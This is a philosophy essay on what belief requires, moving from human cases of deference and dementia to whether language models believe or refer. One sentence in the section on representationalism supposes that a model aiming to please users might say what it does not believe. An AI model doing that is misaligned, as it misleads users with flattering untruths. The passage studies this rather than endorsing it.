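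In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom adds that a person who makes a claim endorses it. The speaker takes on a commitment that can serve as a reason for other claims and may itself need reasons. Mrs. T seems to do part of this, because she answers a question and stands by her answer, which is more than the parrot does. But she can't use the answer as a reason for anything, not even for concluding that McKinley is dead, so by Brandom's standard she has committed herself to hardly anything.

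People can fail this standard too. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, cites an example from Colin Allen and Marc Hauser in which someone learns to sort distributors from other car engine parts by shape. This person could do the job faultlessly and still have no concept of a distributor. Alex, an African grey parrot who worked with the psychologist Irene Pepperberg for thirty years, may have met the standard. He could say how many objects of a given kind he saw. Nelson argues, following the logician Gottlob Frege, that "how many?" always means "how many of what?", so Alex had to connect a number word with a concept of the things he was counting. Alex also called a triangle "three-corner". If Nelson is right, Brandom underestimated some parrots, but the argument still relies on Brandom's own test, because it depends on the connections Alex made between words.

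Donald Davidson took a similar view about belief in general. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he considered a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak tree, apparently thinking that the cat is there. He asked why we should call the dog's state a belief about a tree. A person who believes that a cat is up a tree also has other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn. Davidson thought there was no fixed list of beliefs that someone with the concept of a tree must have. But he argued that without many beliefs like these, there would be no reason to say that a belief was about a tree and not about something else.

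Davidson's holism also limits how wrong a person can be. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) he asked whether the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat really had a belief about the earth. If someone thinks of it as neither a planet nor a large, cool, solid body circling the sun, it is less clear what their belief is about. A mistake is about a particular thing only if a background of correct beliefs makes it so. Most readers will probably feel that the ancients were simply wrong about the earth, and that feeling is important for the other side of the argument.

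Mrs. T's case doesn't show how much background a belief needs. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* distinguishes holism, on which the content of a belief depends on its place in a whole theory or group of theories, from molecularism, on which only a small part of that background matters. A molecularist might say that "chase" means "try to catch" and that people with very different theories can share this meaning. A molecularist could easily accept the verdict on Mrs. T because she has forgotten that assassination involves death, and could treat her forgetting George Washington as irrelevant. The earlier stages of her illness give this reading some support, since on the day she first confused the Senate with the House, she presumably still believed that McKinley was assassinated.

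### Arthritis and elms

In a well-known example from 1979, Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, for instance that it is painful and stiffens the joints. Thuns (2020), in *Semantic Deference and Groundedness*, calls the man Bert. Bert begins to think that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. Bert is mistaken about exactly the kind of fact that a molecularist would consider essential. When his doctor tells him so, he accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh instead.

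We would naturally say that Bert had a false belief about arthritis and that the doctor corrected it. If Bert had meant something else by the word, such as "any ache of this kind", his belief might have been true and the doctor would have had nothing to correct. Burge then imagines that Bert's body and personal history are the same, but that his community also uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There, the same words would express a different belief, one that could well be true. Only other people's use of the word has changed, so Burge concludes that the content of Bert's belief depends partly on his community. This view, called externalism, allows people to have beliefs they couldn't explain correctly.

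Hilary Putnam had made a related point in 1975. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he was using the word of people who can tell them apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. How much a speaker must know still varies with the word. In a passage quoted in Recanati's *Deferential Concepts* (2000), Putnam writes that English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards but not elms from beeches. Someone who had no idea what a tiger looks like wouldn't count as having learned the word.

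Recanati distinguishes two kinds of reliance on experts that can be confused in examples like these. Most people can already identify water, in that they can tell it from gin or olive oil, and they need chemists only to say what it is made of. Putnam needs help identifying an elm even on an ordinary walk, so he relies on others to determine which kind of tree he is talking about when he says "elm".

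### Is a half-understood belief a special kind of belief?

Bert understands a good deal about arthritis, and Putnam at least knows that elms are trees. Dan Sperber was interested in people who understand less, such as believers in religious mysteries. *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* (Sperber, 1997) argues that the word "belief" covers two different psychological states. The mind stores an intuitive belief as a plain fact and uses it freely in reasoning. If you see someone frowning, for example, you may believe that they are worried and act on it without considering why you believe it. A reflective belief is stored inside another belief that gives a reason to accept it.

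Sperber's example is a girl called Lisa, whose science teacher says that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa has always taken "the Sun" to be the name of one particular object, so she doesn't quite know what "suns" could be. But she trusts her teacher. According to Sperber, she stores something like this:

The teacher, who is to be trusted on such matters, said that there are millions of "suns" in the universe.

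The whole has the form V(R), where V is the part that vouches and R is the part it vouches for. Lisa believes V(R) intuitively and R only reflectively. She will repeat R, agree with others who say it and draw a few conclusions from it, such as that there are many suns, so by everyday standards she believes it. Another child, Bob, hears at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows every word but has only a vague idea of what they could mean together, and he believes the sentence in the same way Lisa believes R.

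When a railway employee tells people the time of a train, they often drop the part about who said it and store the time as a fact. Sperber gives two reasons why Lisa doesn't do the same with R, which she heard from her teacher. The first is that it would be risky, because a half-understood sentence could contradict her other beliefs without her noticing. He concedes that minds could be badly designed in this respect, so he puts more weight on the second reason, that Lisa can't do it. To store R as a plain fact she would need a concept of suns, and she has only the word, in mental quotation marks. This second reason depends on the assumption that a person can't think with a word before having an independent concept to go with it, which François Recanati rejects.

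Some reflective beliefs are well understood. Sperber counts much of science as reflective belief, because scientists accept its claims through explicit arguments that they have to think through. A student may first believe a theorem because a teacher says so, then learn the proof and believe it for that reason. Stich's son and a physicist could both believe E = mc² reflectively, the boy on authority and the physicist because of an argument. Sperber's blog post *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* gives a similar example of a child who has just heard of negative numbers and believes in them, "in a sense", because she trusts her teacher.

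Recanati agrees that people believe things they don't understand, but he thinks these are ordinary beliefs with an unusual ingredient. He uses a harder version of Burge's example. A doctor tells a woman that she has arthritis, and she tells her husband, "I have arthritis." She has no idea what arthritis is. The philosopher Keith Donnellan held that such a woman believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Recanati answers that she believes exactly what the doctor believes, namely that she has arthritis.

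She can do this, he argues, because she has a deferential concept. Recanati describes such concepts with a "deferential operator", Rₓ( ), which works like quotation marks in thought. It takes a public word s and a person or community x who understands the word, and yields a concept, Rₓ(s), with the content that s has for x. The woman's concept is R_doctor("arthritis"), so it is about arthritis, because that is what the doctor uses the word for.

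A distinction that philosophers usually apply to words like "I" explains how the two concepts can differ and still have the same content. "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Philosophers call this rule the word's character, and they call the person it refers to on a given occasion its content. When the doctor says "You have arthritis" and the woman says "I have arthritis", "you" and "I" have different characters but refer to the same woman. Recanati thinks "arthritis" works the same way. The character of the woman's concept is roughly "what the doctor calls 'arthritis'". The doctor's concept has a different character, but both concepts have arthritis as their content.

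On this account, Donnellan's simpler view fails when we consider how things might have been. If English speakers had called beeches "elms", the description "the tree called an elm" would have picked out beeches. But when Putnam wonders whether elms could have grown on Mars, he is wondering about elms, not whatever trees people might have called "elms". Recanati therefore uses the description only to fix which tree the concept is about, and keeps it out of the content of the belief.

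This gives Recanati a good explanation of why people hesitate over the boy and the physicist. If the two share a content but their concepts have different characters, it makes sense to say both that they believe the same thing and that they don't. Stich noticed a similar hesitation. He imagined future scientists who have a radically different theory of hydrogen but agree with us that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen. He found that most people without philosophical training wanted to say both yes and no when asked whether these scientists share our belief. But deference can't explain that case, since the future scientists aren't deferring to anyone.

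It is hard to tell from Lisa's reasoning whether Sperber or Recanati is right, because on both accounts she will say little more than that there are many suns. If Sperber is right, she handles the sentence cautiously and remembers it as something her teacher said. If Recanati is right, she can use it like any other belief, but she can draw few conclusions from it because her concept of a sun is so thin. Seeing whether she gives up the sentence when she loses confidence in her teacher would be more informative, but people give up plenty of ordinary beliefs for that reason too. Sperber's main point is that there are two ways of holding something true. He says that this isn't a point about terminology, and that he wouldn't much mind if someone found a better use for the word "belief".

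### Must deference end with someone who understands?

According to Recanati's groundedness thesis, a deferential use of a word is grounded only if someone at the end of the chain uses the word without deferring. The woman relies on her doctor, who may rely on a specialist, but eventually someone must use the word without relying on anyone else for its meaning. If everybody used "elm" as Putnam does, the word would not refer to any particular kind of tree.

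Andrew Woodfield replied in 2000 that deference may never end. Scientists working on a disease can each rely on colleagues for some part of the subject, so that deference runs in a circle with no final authority. Recanati answers that these scientists, like ordinary people who defer to chemists about water, know what they are talking about and rely on others to find out more about it. The groundedness thesis concerns only speakers who depend on others for the content of what they say.

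Woodfield's other objection is that people come to understand words gradually, whereas quotation marks are either present or absent. He accepted that something like the deferential operator is at work when a diner who knows no Czech chooses "kachna" from a menu without knowing that it means duck, but not that it is at work whenever someone has an imperfect grasp of a word, as Bert does. Recanati grants the point and changes his theory. He now says that a public word is itself a concept from the moment a person starts to think with it, and that at first its content comes entirely from other people. As the learner meets elms and begins to recognise them, the word "elm" becomes linked to a second concept, "that type of tree", and the two slowly merge. The new version no longer needs a moment at which the quotation marks disappear, though Recanati admits that he doesn't know how the merging works.

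Another of Woodfield's examples is harder to explain. As Thuns retells it, a boy called Alf hears from his teacher that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches, figures of speech in which a part stands for a whole, as in "all hands on deck". The teacher mistakenly uses the word for all metonymies, a wider class that includes synecdoches. Alf repeats the claim to a linguist, who says it is false, and Alf accepts the correction. If Alf's word had borrowed its content from his teacher, his claim would have been about metonymies and the linguist's reply would not have contradicted it, but it seems to.

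Thuns solves this by distinguishing trust in others about whether a claim is true from reliance on others for what its words mean. Alf trusts his teacher, and later the linguist, about whether the claim is true, but he relies on the wider community of experts throughout for the meaning of "synecdoche". Similarly, Recanati's patient presumably means by "arthritis" what medicine means by it, even if her own doctor is confused. This improves on Recanati's R_doctor, and Recanati can easily accept it because he allows x to be a community.

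But Thuns rejects the groundedness thesis because a whole community can be wrong about what it is talking about. People once thought that fire was an element, yet their word "fire" still referred to fire. Experts on justice or democracy disagree about what these words mean but still think they are discussing the same thing. To find somebody who understands such words well enough to end the chain, we would have to look to ideal future experts, and Thuns would rather give up the thesis than do that.

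Even so, something has to distinguish these words from empty ones. Woodfield imagined a religious sect whose members all say that Jesus Christ and John Lennon are "alpha-enlightened", although nobody, including the guru, has any idea what this means. The members can't give the phrase a meaning by deferring to one another. "Fire" is different because people lit fires, put them out and got burned long before anyone understood combustion. So Recanati seems to be right that deference can't create content out of nothing, though the chain of deference sometimes ends in people's dealings with the thing itself rather than in an expert's understanding of it. Whether a language model can join such a chain is a separate question, about reference.

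### What separates Mrs. T from the arthritis patient?

Burge's patient clearly differs from Mrs. T because he knows a lot about arthritis, while she knows nothing about assassination. Recanati's patient is much more like Mrs. T. This patient has no idea what arthritis is, but Recanati still credits her with the belief that she has it. If using a public word that other people understand is enough, Mrs. T should qualify too, since plenty of people know what "assassinated" means and she once knew it herself. Recanati's theory then seems to imply that Mrs. T believes McKinley was assassinated, but nearly everyone Stich asked denied that she does.

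Willingness to defer doesn't seem to distinguish the patients from Mrs. T. Bert gives up his claim about his thigh as soon as the doctor corrects him, but nothing in Mrs. T's conversation with Stich suggests that she would reject a dictionary's definition. When Stich asks whether an assassinated person dies, she says that she used to know all that, as if the question has an answer that she has lost. She might happily accept somebody else's explanation, but it is hard to believe that saying "I'll take your word for it" would give her the belief back.

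She would have trouble using the explanation, though. If someone told her that to assassinate a person is to kill them for political reasons, she would need to know what killing is, and then what death is. Bert can use his doctor's correction because he knows what joints are and where his thigh is. So people can benefit from deferring only if they already understand other things. Willingness to defer may not matter anyway. Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that externalism, properly understood, doesn't require speakers to defer to anyone in order to share content with them. If they are right, Bert could still have a false belief about arthritis even if he rejected his doctor's correction.

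Sperber's account suggests another difference between Lisa and Mrs. T. Lisa has a reason for accepting her sentence, because she remembers her teacher saying it. Mrs. T gives no sign of accepting hers on anyone's authority, even her younger self's. If she had said, "McKinley was 'assassinated', whatever that means, because I remember being quite sure of it", she would be much more like Lisa, and we would be more inclined to say that she believed it in some sense.

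We can distinguish the cases better by the inferences each person can still draw. Bert can conclude from his supposed arthritis that the pain may last and that he should see a doctor. Recanati's patient knows much less, but she can work out that something is wrong with her, that other people with the same diagnosis have the same condition, and that she could look it up. Mrs. T can't say whether McKinley is alive or dead, though she can perhaps infer that something happened to him, since she offers her sentence when Stich asks what did. The stipulated model is in a similar or worse position, because it can't infer even that much from its sentence about Paris.

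If what matters is which inferences a person can still draw, the difference is also one of degree. Mrs. T forgot things one at a time, and no single loss seems to mark the end of her belief. The boy who says "E = mc²" falls somewhere between her and the physicist. Bert's case suggests that no one inference decides the matter. He is wrong about the part of arthritis's dictionary definition that says it affects the joints, and people still say that he has beliefs about arthritis.

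### Fodor's objection

Jerry Fodor thought it was a mistake to count inferences at all. Much of his work defended the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want, and he wrote that its collapse would be the greatest intellectual catastrophe in human history. *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991) lists holism, the view that the content of a belief depends on everything else a person believes, among the main threats he tried to answer. Holism threatens this practice because explaining people's actions by their beliefs requires different people to share beliefs. "People who believe that it is raining take umbrellas" is useful only if many people can believe that it is raining. If holism were true, perhaps no two people would ever share a belief.

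In *Brandom's Burdens*, Fodor and Ernest Lepore press this kind of objection against Brandom. If a concept is made up of inferences a person can draw, they ask, which inferences are these? They can't be all the good ones. Brandom's examples include the inference from lightning now to thunder soon, and whether that inference is good depends on the weather, not on the rules of English. Nobody knows every such fact, so if grasping a concept required all the good inferences, nobody would have any concepts. Brandom also can't count only the inferences that hold because of what words mean, such as the one from "cat" to "animal". He set out to explain meaning through inference, so he can't use meaning to choose the inferences.

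Brandom avoids the question by saying that people can grasp a concept to different degrees. He says that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium, a chemical element, better than he does. Fodor and Lepore reply that the metallurgist may just know more about tellurium. On their view, having a concept of something means being able to think about it, which doesn't require any particular set of beliefs about it. Philosophers call this position atomism, because each concept could in principle have its content independently of the others. Stich's son and a physicist could then have the same belief about energy and mass, even though the physicist knows far more about both.

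An atomist still has to say what makes a concept about one thing and not another. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor proposed that the link between a concept and what it is about is causal. Dogs cause people to think "dog", but so do foxes on a dark night. According to Fodor, foxes have this effect only because dogs do, whereas dogs would have it even if foxes didn't. The concept is therefore about dogs, and thinking "dog" at the sight of a fox is a mistake. This account doesn't refer to what the person believes about dogs, although people may in practice need some beliefs to recognise a dog.

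Atomism allows Mrs. T to have the belief, but doesn't imply that she does. She would have to be able to think about assassination, and an atomist could treat her answers to the questions about death as evidence that she can't, without making knowledge about death part of having the concept. This is a fair reply to the claim that her case proves holism, but it doesn't explain what she has lost. If her word for assassination still has its old connection with assassinations, Fodor's theory gives no obvious reason to say that she has lost the concept.

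We can remove part of the difficulty by distinguishing what Mrs. T's words mean from what she believes. Thuns observes that when we overhear a stranger say "The White House is threatened with subpoena", we take the words in their legal sense without checking whether the stranger knows what a subpoena is. Similarly, a visitor who overheard Mrs. T could learn that McKinley was assassinated. The externalists' examples explain why her words have that meaning, but she may not believe what the visitor learns from them. Recanati would object that this repeats Donnellan's mistake of separating what a person says from what she thinks. His objection is convincing for the woman with arthritis, who can worry about her diagnosis, ask about it and act on it, but Mrs. T can only repeat her sentence.

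## Which theories of belief would count a language model as a believer?

A visitor could learn from Mrs. T that McKinley was assassinated, and a tourist can learn from ChatGPT that Paris is the capital of France. People naturally say that ChatGPT knows what the capital of France is, and nearly all philosophers hold that whoever knows something also believes it, which would mean that ChatGPT believes Paris is the capital. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls this the easiest argument for beliefs in language models, but finds it too simple. People also learn things from dictionaries, and they learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but dictionaries and snow carry information without knowing anything. Whether a language model has beliefs as well as information depends on what makes an internal state a belief. Philosophers have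 several theories about that, and some would count the stipulated model as a believer much more easily than others.

### Belief as a state that ought to be true

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that truth is belief's standard of correctness. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't is not a mistake, but believing it is, even if the belief makes you a more confident cook. Since imagining and believing can represent exactly the same situation, a state that represents Paris as the capital of France is a belief only if it would be defective if it were false.

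This makes it hard to count a model that has only learned to predict text as a believer. If all its training text had named Lyon as the capital of France, the model would represent France wrongly, but it would have made no mistake by the only standard it was trained to meet. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this is so even if the model builds an internal picture of the world, because a simpler, inaccurate picture might predict the text better and so meet that standard. They conclude that models trained only in this way don't generally have beliefs.

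Fine-tuning can give a model's internal states the further function of being true, if human raters reward truthful answers and training adjusts the model's parameters to earn more reward. Hofweber and colleagues think a camera could have a similar effect by making those states responsive to what is in front of the camera. They think training on text that developers chose because it was true could also do this, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They admit that raters can reward only answers that seem true to them, and they leave that problem open.

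The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had reached a harsher conclusion in 2022, in passages that Levinstein and Herrmann quote at length. He wrote that a "bare-bones" model only predicts sequences of words. Some of these sequences are true or false sentences, but this matters only to the people asking the questions. He allowed that a model stores knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but thought its internal mechanisms could not themselves be sensitive to truth.

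Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this last claim doesn't follow. An investor may care only about profit, but she still has beliefs about companies because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, telling true sentences from false ones could help a model predict text. What training rewards therefore doesn't settle how a system earns the reward. But accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some circumstances, so Levinstein and Herrmann think researchers have to find out empirically whether models have beliefs.

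Experiments with probes support this reply by showing that a model's activations often separate true sentences from false ones. But they don't answer the argument about standards, because Hofweber and colleagues can agree that a model tracks truth as a means of predicting text and still deny that its states are defective when they are false.

A different problem with their argument is that it may prove too much. Natural selection favoured human brains that helped people survive and reproduce, and true beliefs were presumably useful for that. If that usefulness is enough to make truth the standard for human beliefs, it is hard to see why usefulness for prediction couldn't do the same for a model's states. The distinction between models with and without fine-tuning therefore looks less secure than the idea that belief has a standard. The distinction matters little in practice, since developers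 fine-tune the chatbots most people use.

This theory does not require concept mastery. The stipulated model could meet its condition if its makers had rewarded it for getting the sentence right and its state represented Paris at all. However, a kitchen thermometer is also defective when it gives a false reading, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. Being subject to a standard of truth is therefore at most one of the things a belief needs.

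### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske held that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and has the right causes and effects. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models have internal states that represent things, but unsure whether those states have the right causes and effects.

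For the first half, they collect five requirements from philosophical theories of representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, help to cause its behaviour and interact roughly as they would in ordinary reasoning. These states should also mirror the structure of what they represent and have arisen through a selection process, such as evolution or training.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. To check that the model itself used this information, the researchers altered the activations to match a different position, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. The model also coped with games from the quarter of possibilities that the researchers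 had left out of its training. Other researchers later argued that it chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour look less psychological.

They don't think a lack of sensory grounding prevents models from representing the world, since cats are causally connected to a model's activations through writing about cats, and many models now process images too.

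The second half of the condition is harder to meet because beliefs help to produce actions, usually together with desires. Goldstein and Levinstein's most serious worry is that a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. If an internal state guides the model under one wording but not another, it hardly seems to be a belief. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second reply is risky because it could excuse any inconsistency unless researchers had an independent way to find out what the model believed. Goldstein and Levinstein still think representationalists will eventually be able to settle the question, since researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

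How much mastery of concepts representationalism requires depends on what counts as "the right causes and effects". If a belief has to take part in ordinary reasoning, a state that represents Paris as a capital should tend to produce one that represents it as a city. The stipulated model's state produces only a verdict on one sentence, so it doesn't meet this requirement. A more lenient representationalist might count what the state would do if the model had other states for it to combine with, as the theory that Stich attacked does for Mrs. T's last remaining sentence. The stipulated model might then qualify as a believer, but only if its state would combine with the others in the right way, which the model's description doesn't specify.

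### Belief as a bundle of dispositions

Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that beliefs, like personality traits, should be defined by the believer's tendencies rather than by their internal workings. Extraverts are people who tend to act, feel and think in certain ways, and anyone with the same tendencies would be just as extraverted even if their brain worked quite differently. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend who buys a pair. Nobody could list all these dispositions, and each holds only if other things are equal, so a believer might say nothing to a sensitive friend, or wear the dungarees to get rid of a suitor.

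Since some of these dispositions involve conscious experience, Schwitzgebel thinks a system without experience could be a borderline believer at best. His earlier paper *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* describes such "in-between" cases, in which it isn't quite right either to say that someone has a belief or to deny it. He doesn't expect people to agree soon about whether AI systems are conscious, so he introduces a substitute, "belief*", that leaves experience out.

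One of his examples of a belief* is that Paris is the capital of France. A model has this belief* if it consistently answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France and often relies on the fact when writing about something else. It should rarely deny the fact or its obvious consequences, or profess ignorance, and it should draw those consequences when they matter to what it is writing. All this should stay fairly stable until the model meets contrary evidence.

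In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly answered cobalt. He concluded that models of the time probably had no beliefs* about such things. But he found them stable enough about widely known facts, and good enough at drawing conclusions from them, to believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Models have become far more capable since then, so they would presumably now meet the same test for many more beliefs*. Schwitzgebel doesn't think there is a sharp boundary, and he recommends asking whether the word is good enough for the purpose at hand.

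The stipulated model is always consistent, but like Mrs. T, it has only a small part of the bundle of dispositions, so it falls far short of belief*. This theory doesn't separately require concept mastery, but having the dispositions involves a good deal of it. Anyone who reliably draws the obvious conclusions from "Paris is the capital of France" has at least begun to master the concept of a capital.

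Experiments can easily reduce the bundle to a single disposition. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Schwitzgebel's work and measures belief by how consistently a model answers questions. By that measure alone, the stipulated model would be a believer. Ward and colleagues also check for coherence, so a model that accepts "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird", for example, should accept "Blackbirds have wings". But they score only models that accept both premises, so the stipulated model would neither pass nor fail. They acknowledge that question-answering gives only a narrow view of what a model believes.

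### Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, or we can rely on the thing's design, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. The third way, which he calls the intentional strategy, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way.

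David Lewis proposed a related theory in 1974. He imagined that we knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl and had to work out which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of him. In *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, Pautz adds a role for conscious experience. That would make the theory as hard to apply to language models as Schwitzgebel's full account.

Dennett says that his strategy works on clams, thermostats, and even lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". But attributing a belief about France and a desire to be accurate to the stipulated model would not help us predict anything more, because the model does only one thing and we can predict that from its design, as we do with the alarm clock. The strategy also assumes that an agent will see the implications of its beliefs that matter in its situation.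 An agent with no grasp of capitals or countries would see none, so this theory too requires some concept mastery.

Current systems produce much more behaviour to predict. Goldstein and Levinstein point to coding agents, which divide large tasks into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. One natural explanation is that the agent believes a certain file contains a bug and wants to remove it. But the agent's goals come from the user's instructions, it may start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have given it only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that nobody has yet settled whether models have sufficiently robust dispositions to act.

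### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

If belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, researchers can test how well attributing beliefs to a model predicts what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases from each of three areas. In one, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher.

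Smolin and Wilder gave each model sixteen prompts about every case. Three asked for a probability, such as that of the patient having the disease, and the other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision prompts came in matching sets. One prompt might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least one in three. Another offered a bet that would win 2 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the bet yields 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when p is above one in three. A third prompt described missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. An agent that maximised its average payoff would make the same decision on all three.

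Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers to a case. They interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision, they used the formula

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The values of α and β could differ between prompts, but β had to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. This restriction matters because a sufficiently flexible formula could squeeze almost any behaviour out of one number.

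In the main test, Smolin and Wilder estimated z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The formula was much less accurate for weaker models, which also treated equivalent prompts differently and often needed to be surer to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two of the three areas and tested it on the third.

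A simpler way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask it once. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability that the model assents by the probability that it either assents or dissents. If it gives 0.6 to answers like "yes", 0.15 to answers like "no" and the rest to evasions, the strength of its belief is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Smolin and Wilder's results offer some support for using a single question, though they asked for a numerical estimate. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together. But neither method can establish that the model has a belief to measure. Hofweber and colleagues present their formula as a measure for systems that already have beliefs, and it would give the stipulated model a strength close to 1.

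For an interpretationist like Dennett, the good fit is direct evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about cases like these. It shows much less about understanding. Suppose a clerk converts patient profiles into risk scores with a formula he can't explain, then uses the scores to answer questions about bets and screening. Each patient's score would predict his answers extremely well. He would have to understand something about probabilities and payoffs, but he might not know what a kidney is. The fit also measures how consistent the answers are with one another, and a model could be consistently wrong. The fit couldn't be measured for the stipulated model, because it always gives the same verdict and makes no decisions.

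A representationalist would also want to know whether z corresponds to anything the model stores. The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a model could have worked out a similar estimate from scratch each time. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models each write five separate passages of reasoning about a case, and took five probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage came before. The model's parameters evidently fix part of the belief, and what it has just written fixes another part. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

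### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers has proposed a way to use such results without first settling that dispute. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his explanation that quasi-belief is defined exactly as interpretationists define belief. Chalmers only stipulates this as the meaning of a new word, so someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness or understanding can accept it too. Congdon finds the term useful for saying, for example, that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare.

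Chalmers also argues that the quasi-beliefs belong to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, not to the model itself. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that different passages of reasoning lead the same model to different estimates.

The stipulated model does not even quasi-believe that Paris is the capital of France, because its one verdict is too little for quasi-belief for the same reason that it is too little for belief on Dennett's theory. The prefix "quasi-" only removes the claim that the system really has a mind, so a quasi-belief has to explain as much behaviour as a belief does.

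| Theory | Condition for believing that Paris is the capital of France | Stipulated model | Chatbot of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable to truth | A representation of this that is defective if false (necessary, but not enough) | Could meet it, depending on its training | Probably meets it after fine-tuning |
| Stored representation | An internal state that represents this and guides reasoning and action | No, unless unused powers count | Probably has the representation; its role is unsettled |
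| Dispositions | A broad pattern of speaking, inferring, acting and feeling | No | Belief*, but at best an in-between case of belief if it isn't conscious |
| Best prediction | Beliefs and desires that predict its behaviour reliably and in many situations | No | Yes for decisions like those tested; unsettled for lasting goals |
| Quasi-belief | The same as for best prediction, with no claim about a mind | No | Yes, to the extent that the predictions succeed |

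## Do a model's words and internal states refer to things in the world?

Some theories of belief require a model to have a state that is about Paris before it can believe anything about the city. Philosophers have tried two ways of showing that a model could have such a state. One is to examine what training does to the model's activations. The other is to start with the word "Paris", which people had used to talk about the city for centuries before any model produced it.

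### How a state could come to be about Paris

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, published in its final version in February 2026, starts with a model's internal states. It relies on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents partly by what the state is for. On their account, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about the thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

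Every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire, so if carrying information were enough for reference, almost everything would refer to something. The selection condition rules out most of these cases and also makes error possible. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so hearts are for pumping blood, and a heart that stops has failed. Similarly, a state that exists because it carried information about Paris has failed if it misrepresents Paris.

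Suppose a model has a "Paris state", a pattern of activation that appears when a text concerns Paris and influences what the model writes about the city. People write about living in Paris, visiting it and governing France from it. If the French government had sat in Lyon, millions of sentences would have been different. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would then have produced different parameters and a different Paris state. So the state carries information about the city by way of people and their writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world affects even the order of words. Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, lists his arrival, his look around and his victory in the order they happened.

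The chain from the city to the model's internal state is long, but so are the chains behind many human thoughts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because they have learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. In their 2026 summary of the argument, they acknowledge that a model depends on people for all its connections to the world, which makes it substantially different from animals and people.

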